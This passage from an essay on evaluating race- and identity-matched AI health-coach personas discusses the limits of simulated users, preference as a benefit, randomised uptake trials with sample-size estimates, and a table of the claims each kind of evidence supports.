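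Simulated users can't show whether real people would trust a coach or stop smoking. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 people to work out what might be wrong in medical scenarios. Those who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. When a language model played the patient, the figure was 60.7%, and the simulated patients did well on different scenarios than people did. The chatbots in that study are now old, but people struggled partly because they left out information and ignored some suggestions, and a better simulated patient would have to imitate that.

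Simulated users are also too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative, showed less frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

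Simulated users may be least accurate for the groups that matching is supposed to help. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real users by an average of 11.7 percentage points for White speakers of standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American English. Telling the simulator to play a Black user may not solve this. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) found that models playing some groups, such as people with impaired vision, sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. The models were from 2023, and the problem varied between groups. Still, if a simulated Black smoker likes the Black coach, the result may only reflect what the model has learned about how Black people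 are supposed to react.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept such simulations as a supplement, for example in pilot studies. That role makes sense here because a developer could use them to discard personas that give bad advice, then test the rest on people.

### Is preference a benefit in itself?

One objection to testing for better outcomes is that it demands too much. A woman who asks for a female doctor doesn't have to prove that she will recover faster. She may simply be more comfortable, and it is her body and her decision. Someone who wants a coach with a familiar accent could make the same argument, and might otherwise not use a coach at all.

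Research on treatment preferences and therapy studies of preference accommodation provide some support for this. *Taking a chance* points out that getting a preferred treatment can bring personal satisfaction and also affect objective results. In one weight-loss trial, preferences affected weight, cholesterol, glucose and insulin. *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* adds that people assigned a treatment they don't want may drop out more or follow it less closely.

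The company can test the part of the objection about willingness to seek help by randomising whether people see a matched or an unmatched coach in their invitation, instead of randomising those who already use the coach. If 12% of people start the programme after seeing a matched coach and 9% after seeing an unmatched one, and the coach helps 20% of starters in each group to quit, then matching raises the number of people helped to quit from 18 to 24 per 1,000 invitations. Comparing quit rates only among people who started would show no benefit from matching, so the company should report uptake separately.

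Detecting this difference in uptake would take about 1,640 invitations per group, while detecting the difference in quitters would take about 9,000, even if nobody quit without the coach. A company that can afford only the smaller trial may rely on uptake if it already has good evidence that the coach works. It should still check that the coach helps the additional people who start, since those who start only because the coach matches their identity may be less determined to quit.

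If users want a particular persona and it does no harm, their comfort and autonomy are reason enough to offer it, even if it doesn't raise quit rates. This justifies letting users choose from a menu, but not guessing their race and assigning them a match, or claiming that the persona works better. Preferences can also change quickly with experience, so the company should let users switch coaches after trying one. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, after five minutes with an assigned partner, 70% of people who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human.

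### What a developer may claim

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A survey of stated preferences | Many users say they would choose this persona |
| Tests with simulated users | In these tests, the persona's advice was as accurate as the neutral version's |
| Ratings from a crossed, randomised trial | Users rate a matched persona more highly |
| Randomised invitations | More people start, or stay, when they see a match |
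| A crossed trial with a real outcome, in which the model writes in character | The matched version helps users more, perhaps because its advice is different |
| The same trial with the advice held constant | The match itself helps users more |
| A trial that randomises people to choose or be assigned | Letting users choose helps them more, or less, than assigning a persona |

Each claim applies only to the kinds of users, personas and tasks in the trial, and to the follow-up period. A developer can also make a claim from a null result if the trial was large enough. With 3,880 people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.06 either side of the estimate. If the estimate were zero, the developer could say that any average benefit of matching is probably smaller than the 0.09 found in therapy. With 80 people, the interval would extend 0.44 either side, and the developer couldn't tell whether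 matching had a benefit of that size.
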